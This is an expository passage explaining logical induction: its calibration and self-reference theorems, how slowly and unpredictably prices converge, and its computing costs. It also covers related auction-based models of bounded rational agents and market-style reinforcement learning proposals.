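From the second cluster on, the market appears well calibrated only briefly, about a tenth of the way into each cluster, when the proportion passes 50 percent. Yet no better price was available. A stronger version of the theorem about pseudorandom lists implies that the price approaches 50 cents here, provided that the digits are unpredictable. This version applies only to patient selection rules, which place a limited total weight on the sentences that arrive before an earlier one can settle, so they can't select a whole cluster of a million sentences that all depend on one digit.

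The first result about calibration, recurring unbiasedness, allows for such swings. Take any list of sentences that a fast program can write and the axioms settle, and any selection rule of the kind described above, patient or not. The market's average error is the average over the selected sentences of

price − truth value,

where the truth value is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. The theorem says that the average error comes back arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. If it converges at all, it converges to 0.

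To see why, suppose the average error stayed away from 0. As the average covers more sentences, each new one can move it less, so eventually it can't jump from well above 0 to well below and must stay on one side. If it stayed above 0.1, prices would be too high on average, and a trader that sold the selected amounts would eventually gain at least 10 cents per share. Too many of these bets might be open at once, so the published proof uses a general tool for dividing a trader's money among many investments. But if the average error keeps crossing 0, neither steady selling nor steady buying is sure to make a profit, so this argument doesn't rule that out.

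Calibration in the usual sense follows when the rule selects sentences by price. Suppose the rule selects those priced between 75 and 85 cents, with the edges smoothed. If the proportion of true sentences among them converges, its limit is between 75 and 85 percent. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, again and again.

A forecaster can cheat on calibration by giving 80 percent to some claims that are certainly true, to offset others at 80 percent that are true less often than that. Recurring unbiasedness makes this harder because it applies to every selection rule that a fast program can carry out. If such a program can pick out the certain claims, the average error on them would stay at minus 0.2, which recurring unbiasedness rules out.

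### When answers come back in time

The second result, unbiasedness from feedback, is that the average error does converge to 0, under the extra condition that the selected sentences are far enough apart in time. A program must be able to compute whether each sentence is true before the next one is due, in a number of steps at most proportional to the number of the next selected day. The schedule of days must also be easy to compute.

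With feedback, a trader can cash out of each bet before making the next. By the time the next sentence is due, a fast program can work out the answer to the last one, so the old sentence's price is close to 0 or 1 by provability induction. A trader that sold shares of the old sentence can then buy them back at nearly their true value.

This allows a trader to profit from swings too. Suppose the average error rises to 0.1 infinitely often, even if it falls back each time. At each selected sentence, a trader can sell shares equal in number to 5 percent of its money. It never loses more than it started with, because each bet risks only a small part of what it has left. When the average error after N fully selected sentences is 0.1, its money has grown by a factor of at least about e^(0.0025N), ignoring small differences in buying back the shares. That is a factor of 12 after 1,000 sentences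 and about 72 billion after 10,000. The trader may lose most of this money before the next peak, but the peaks in its money have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

The clusters show why the condition is necessary. A trader that bet on every sentence would have open bets on a whole cluster before it learned the digit. If we pick single sentences far enough apart that there is time to compute each Ackermann digit before the next sentence, the theorem applies and the average error on those sentences converges to 0.

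Neither result guarantees good calibration by a given day. Both apply to the market's unconditional probabilities, not its probabilities given how earlier sentences turned out. Garrabrant and colleagues considered testing those conditional probabilities, which would account for the clusters. But after n − 1 sentences there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sequences of outcomes to condition on, and many small errors could add up.

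### Sentences about the market's own prices

The market's prices are computed by a program, so we can also test what the market has learned about itself. Given a list of sentences, we can form for each n the claim "the price of sentence n on day n is between 60 and 70 cents". If a fast program can write the list and the axioms can prove the results of computations, the price of this claim on day n approaches $1 on days when it is true and $0 on days when it is false. The theorem doesn't cover days when the price of sentence n is very close to 60 or 70 cents, although the excluded range can shrink towards nothing as n grows.

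Sentences that contradict their own price fall inside that zone. Let the nth sentence be true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. No price is correct for it, as with the 50-cent version in the section on traders. By the paradox resistance theorem, the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. The theorem holds under the same conditions for any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.8.

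Suppose the price were below 75 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could start buying when the price falls below 77.5 cents, and buy more as it falls, up to a full share at 75 cents or less. Whenever it buys, the price is below 80 cents, so the sentence is true. Running the market's program proves this, so the share is eventually worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader gains at least 22.5 cents per share, and it limits its losses by keeping at most one share open. If the price were above 85 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit by selling, because the sentence would be false each time. The same argument works for narrower bands around 80 cents, so the price has to approach 80 cents wherever it starts.

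Garrabrant and colleagues suggest imagining a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, your probability for this very claim will be below 80 percent. If you become confident in the claim, your probability rises above 80 percent and the claim is false. If you become doubtful, your probability falls below 80 percent and the claim is true. The only stable answer is so close to 80 percent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

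The price is slightly below 80 cents on some days and at or slightly above it on others. Recurring unbiasedness means that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to 80 percent. Each sentence is either true or false, and a trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents would gain about 20 cents whenever it bought and about 80 cents whenever it sold. A permitted trader can't switch abruptly, and on late enough days the price is too close to 80 cents for that trader to make unlimited gains.

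## How much the guarantee promises, and how soon

The theorem only limits what a trader can win, although a common summary, that the market does at least as well as any trader in its class, makes it sound like a ranking of forecasters by accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) write in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* that no polynomial-time trader can dominate a logical inductor. They treat this as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea in economics that prices already reflect what traders know, so nobody can reliably beat them.

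### What the limit compares

Many traders make no forecasts, so they have no accuracy to compare. For example, the winnings of a trader that buys the cheaper of "A" and "not not A" only measure how far the prices break one rule. A trader that never places an order wins nothing, and the theorem means that no fast trader with limited losses can win more than some fixed sum. The comparison is between trading on a pattern and accepting the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that this guarantee is enough for the market to learn.

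If a trader does make forecasts, we can turn the limit on its winnings into a comparison of accuracy. Let q be the forecast, p the price and v the truth value of the claim, and suppose the trader orders q − p shares. Its profit is (q − p)(v − p), and a little algebra gives

(v − p)² − (v − q)² = 2 × profit − (q − p)².

The left side is the market's squared error minus the forecaster's. If the price is 0.5, the forecast is 0.8 and the claim is true, the profit is 15 cents and the difference in squared error is 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21.

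Over a series of claims, the market's total squared error can exceed the forecaster's by at most twice the trader's winnings. In the 2016 algorithm, the tenth trader on the list can't win more than 6,144 dollars with a budget of 1 dollar. As long as this trader stays within its budget, the gap in total squared error is below 12,288. That is a useful bound over a million claims, where it averages about 0.012 per claim. It rules out nothing over the first 10,000 claims, because it averages more than 1 per claim and the squared error on one claim is never more than 1.

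The market of Kelly bettors had a much tighter guarantee, a bound on log loss that held after every claim, including the first. A similar bound holds for a Kelly bettor in the logical inductor, but only if each bet settles before the next is placed. When bets overlap, the limit on the bettor's winnings no longer keeps the gap in log loss small.

### When many claims settle together

Suppose claims arrive in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on. All the proofs for a batch come out together, after its last claim has gone on sale. Every claim is true, the market prices each at 50 cents, and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.9. The forecaster's log loss is lower than the market's by 0.588 per claim. But a trader who bets on these forecasts can use its money only once per batch. If it spreads 99 percent of its money over each batch, its money grows 1.99-fold per batch, however many claims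 the batch contains.

The limit of 6,144 dollars allows this to happen 12 times. By then the market has mispriced about 111 billion claims, and its log loss exceeds the forecaster's by about 65 billion. This trader can't force a correction sooner, though some other trader may.

No forecasting method can do as well as every rival at every date when answers come this late. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) shows this with a series of fair coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. They learn how each coin landed only after their last prediction about it. The best prediction is always 50 percent, which gives a squared error of 0.25 each time. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty has an error of 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The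 next table assumes that the first four coins land tails, the fifth heads and the sixth tails.

| Coins so far | Predictions so far | Total error of the forecaster at 50 percent | Total error of the gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,111 | 277.75 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 1,111 |
| 6 | 111,111 | 27,777.75 | 101,111 |

After the fifth coin, the gambler leads by 15 percent of the largest error anyone could have made. If a second gambler always predicts tails, every other forecaster must favor the correct side of every coin to avoid falling this far behind one of the two gamblers. Because the coins are fair, every forecaster fails at this infinitely many times, so its average shortfall can't go to zero.

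Weighting later predictions less, so that every coin counts equally, would solve the problem for this series. But the weights depend on how fast the delays grow, and they fail if forecasters have to predict coin k as many as 10 to the power 10ᵏ times.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead compare forecasters only on predictions spaced so that each is made after the answer to the previous one arrives. Their algorithm, EvOp, eventually matches any forecaster in its pool that gives the true probabilities on some part of the series. This is slow, since the first ten coins yield only ten usable comparisons from more than a billion predictions. The guarantee also does not apply if the best forecaster in the pool is good but imperfect. The patient traders in the proofs about logical inductors use the same method, ignoring most claims while they wait for an earlier one to settle.

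### Money tied up in open bets

This waiting determines how quickly a trader can correct a pricing mistake. Suppose every claim on a list is true and the market keeps pricing new ones at 50 cents. Trader 10 can start on day 10 with a budget of 1 dollar. It stakes 99 percent of its money on one claim, waits for the proof, and repeats this with the next claim. After 12 wins it has about 3,857 dollars. A thirteenth bet at 50 cents would take it past its limit of 6,144 dollars in the worlds where the claim is true, so the market must have raised the price by then.

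| Day on which the proof of the claim from day n appears | Day of the thirteenth bet |
|---|---|
| n + 1 | 22 |
| 2n | 40,960 (about 112 years) |
| 10n | 10¹³ (about 27 billion years) |
| 2ⁿ | beyond any number that could be written out |

In the last row, the second bet takes place on day 1,024 and the third on day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits.

A trader can speed up the correction with money it has earned elsewhere. If it makes its 12 wins on claims that settle overnight, then on day 22 it can stake 99 percent of its 3,857 dollars on a slow claim. To keep the trader within its limit, the market must then price that claim above 62 cents, even though no slow claim has settled. The price has to rise whether or not the claim is true, because the limit covers every plausible world. This helps if a method that works on quick claims also works on slow ones. If the method fails on slow claims,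 the trader may not lose its money until they settle.

### No program can compute the waiting time

The dates in the last table assume a known schedule of proofs. For theorems in general, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute how long the price takes to approach 1.

Suppose such a program existed. Given any sentence and any margin, it outputs a day, and if the sentence is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of a dollar on every later day. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

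1. Look for a proof of the sentence. If one turns up, answer "theorem".
2. For each of the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, get the day from the program and compute the sentence's prices on later days. If one of them is at or below 1 minus the margin, answer "not a theorem".

If the sentence is a theorem, the first search eventually finds a proof, and the second never gives a wrong answer because the price stays within every margin after the stated day. If the sentence isn't a theorem, the first search never ends, but by non-dogmatism the price settles below a dollar. If it settles at 70 cents, for example, it will be under 75 cents on some day after the one given for a margin of 1/4, and the second search will find that day. So the two searches together always give the right answer. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this for arithmetic, so the program we started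 with can't exist.

The proof assumes only that a program computes the market's prices and that the prices of sentences that aren't theorems settle below a dollar. Both are also true of the useless market that prices every sentence at 0 until its proof appears. That market's waiting times are the lengths of proofs, and no program can compute a limit on those either. The result therefore applies to any computable method that separates theorems from all other sentences in the long run, not only to markets.

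A timetable might still exist for learning a particular list of theorems, such as claims about programs whose running times we know. The limits on winnings don't provide one, because they restrict how many mistakes can occur but not when.

### What a day's prices cost

The waiting times above are in market days, and a market day can take any amount of computing. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They expect a market that computes more each day to need fewer days to settle, but they leave this trade-off for others to work out. Three parts of the algorithm make it impractical.

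The algorithm goes through programs in a fixed order, regardless of how good they are. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, roughly 12 characters of text. If the list is in order of length, a useful program of that size may not place its first order until about day 10³⁰. Its weight in the trading firm would then be 1 divided by 2 raised to the power 10³⁰.

The market maker's allowance halves every day, which makes the price search harder. If the search needs price steps of about 2⁻ⁿ on day n, then on day 30 ten sentences have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of prices.

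The budgeter's work grows too. If a trader deals in one new sentence a day, the budgeter has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false to check by day 100.

Better methods could reduce some of this computation. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow subject and a small set of very fast traders, and finding approximate prices with gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They leave open whether such a market would learn to respect logical patterns in practice. Since then, nobody seems to have published a faster logical inductor or a bound on a logical inductor's errors by a given day. Levine's September 2026 survey still presents the result through the 2016 criterion.

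### Does a guarantee about the long run mean anything today?

The guarantee concerns the limit, so it doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues in effect prove this in a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with any others, the result is still a logical inductor. A trader can gain only a limited amount from those days, so the change can't turn limited winnings into unlimited ones. A market could therefore price every sentence at 0 for its first billion years and still meet the criterion.

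The 2016 algorithm does better than the criterion because it explicitly limits what each trader can win. But the limit doubles with each place on the list. For the trader in place 100, it is about 10³⁰ dollars, so the limits help only with traders near the top.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) goes further and claims that no theory could tell us at what odds to bet with our colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture. It says the most we can ask is that a reasoner who faces many problems learns to handle them well. The paper states this without proof, but the uncomputable waiting times support part of it.

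Philosophers have also looked for rules that apply every day. The rule that Pettigrew develops from Hacking's weaker test applies from the first day, but it allows almost any probability for an open question. A person who hasn't computed a remote digit of pi may give 99 percent to its being a 7, because a world where it is a 7 is still open. The logical induction criterion excludes such confidence in the long run if the digits are unpredictable, but it also permits 99 percent today, so neither rule requires the person to answer 10 percent today.

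Garrabrant and colleagues defend logical induction by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. His predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run it, yet its basic idea of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. Logical induction might likewise lead to useful algorithms, but that hope is not evidence for the present one.

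### What resistance to exploitation leaves out

Even a market that nobody can exploit may reason badly about questions on which no bet ever pays. Garrabrant and colleagues give Fermat's last theorem as an example. In 1993, a mathematician could explain what would follow if the theorem were false, such as the existence of certain unusual elliptic curves. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor then completed the proof. In strict logic, anything follows if the theorem is false, including 1 = 2, but the mathematician's earlier answer still seems better.

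The market may give sensible answers to such questions before the proof arrives, because it still has to allow for worlds where the theorem is false. Once the proof is on the list, the price of "Fermat's last theorem is false" goes to 0. Bets that depend on that sentence can't make any trader rich, so the criterion doesn't constrain the answers.

Another gap is how new theories are invented. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's laws, and when general relativity explained the mismatch, they counted that as strong evidence for the theory. A logical inductor can do something similar when a new trader arrives whose method fits old data. But it can invent the method only by going through all fast programs in order, which leaves out the hard part of Einstein's work, coming up with the theory.

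Garrabrant and colleagues accept these gaps and claim only that the criterion captures part of good reasoning. Coherence, calibration and sensible self-knowledge all follow from one requirement that doesn't explicitly include any of them, so the requirement is unlikely to be arbitrary, though this doesn't show that it is complete. *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that a weaker condition gives the same theorems. If that is right, the criterion may also be stronger than necessary in places.

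### A market that cannot concentrate

The 2016 algorithm has no way to focus on sentences relevant to a particular question, as a person curious about Goldbach's conjecture would. It prices whatever sentences its traders mention, whether or not anyone cares about them.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate program that allocates computing time. It would query a partly trained logical inductor about which facts are related to the question, and would train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of the time. They describe the idea as purely speculative.

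If an agent uses market prices to estimate the reward from each action and always takes the best, a price that is too low may stay too low, because bets on an action's reward never settle once the agent stops taking that action. The agent could sometimes act at random so that bets on every action keep settling. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require this, and they build a different market in which the traders compete to make the decision.

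### Hypotheses that bid to decide

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions, each time picking one of finitely many options and receiving a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent didn't take. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and estimates the reward for taking it. They call this estimate the hypothesis's promise.

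Every hypothesis has an account, and each round is an auction:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money in its account if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder chooses the option, and its bid becomes the agent's own estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

A hypothesis whose promises are accurate breaks even, and one that promises too much runs out of money. The budgeter in the logical inductor would stop such a trader for good and rely on copies with larger budgets. Here each hypothesis has a single account that stays open, because every hypothesis receives a small allowance in each round. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. These allowances shrink, but their sum for each hypothesis is infinite, so every hypothesis can eventually afford another try.

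The allowances also give this market a guarantee that holds at every date. No account can go below zero, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowances paid out. After 1,000 rounds this total is about 12.3, so the agent's estimates have been too high by at most 0.012 per round on average. This bound doesn't show that the agent chose well, since an agent that always expects zero reward never overestimates.

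A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that meets two requirements, which together lead to good choices. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the predictions by an ever larger total.

Suppose that in round t the agent can either take a stated sum or receive a dollar if binary digit number 2ᵗ of pi is a 1. One hypothesis always recommends the stated sum and promises exactly that amount. This promise always holds, so from some round on the agent can't expect less than the stated sum. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, the reward exceeds this promise by about 1 cent per test on average, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis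 forever. The same is true of hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 50 cents. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of 50 cents and the stated sum. Its rewards must keep up with its estimates, so it has to learn to take the digit when the stated sum is below 50 cents and the sum when it is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove this more generally. If a fast program can identify options with guaranteed rewards, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those guarantees. The same holds for options whose payoffs are unpredictable but have a known average.

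As with the logical inductor, this guarantee is weaker than doing at least as well as every rival. Suppose one option always pays 50 cents, and the other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the first option and nothing if it chooses the second. Whichever option the agent chooses, the other would have paid 50 cents more, so a deterministic agent's average regret can never fall to zero. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 50 cents nearly every time, which is the most it can actually get.

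Two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Each agent is guaranteed only the reward it could secure against the worst possible opponent.

The agent's running time is much better understood than a logical inductor's. If the hypotheses may use a number of steps proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that may grow as slowly as we like. Except in trivial cases, g(t) alone is not enough. The agent's auction only has to find the highest bid, while a logical inductor has to search for prices.

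But the agent lacks the logical inductor's coherence, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified requirement could add it. They also only partly answer the objection about choosing what to think about. The agent could choose between two computations, but it learns to maximise the current round's reward, so a hypothesis earns nothing for recommending a lemma that becomes useful only ten rounds later.

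### Paying for preparation

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite both kinds of market as models of reasoners with limited computing power. They propose designs for reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from rewards. In their "deep market", sub-agents bid for the right to act and collect the reward. As in the auction above, no sub-agent can bid more than its wealth, and new sub-agents receive an allowance. The winner pays its bid to the previous owner, so it can earn money by improving the situation before selling it.

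For example, one sub-agent might pay 20 cents for the right to act and do preparation that brings no reward. If it then sells the right for 60 cents to another sub-agent, which finishes the task and collects a dollar, each makes 40 cents. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, the first would have lost its 20 cents. A chain of payments like this could in principle reward a program for proving a lemma that another program needs.

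Their wide market divides the situation into many goods, and sub-agents buy only the ones they can use. Like a logical inductor, the market has to price many things at once, and each participant needs to understand only a small part. They also argue that anyone could improve any aspect of such a system by adding a trader that profits from a beneficial change, though they concede that this claim still needs formal results.

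These are proposals without experiments. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that a deep market can carry out the same calculation as a given neural network, but they set the wealth of its sub-agents by hand to match the network, so the example doesn't show that trading would lead to those values. For the wide market, they assume that some effective routine can find the prices at which supply meets demand, though they note that this calculation is often intractable in standard economic models. The 2016 algorithm carries out the same step by brute force.
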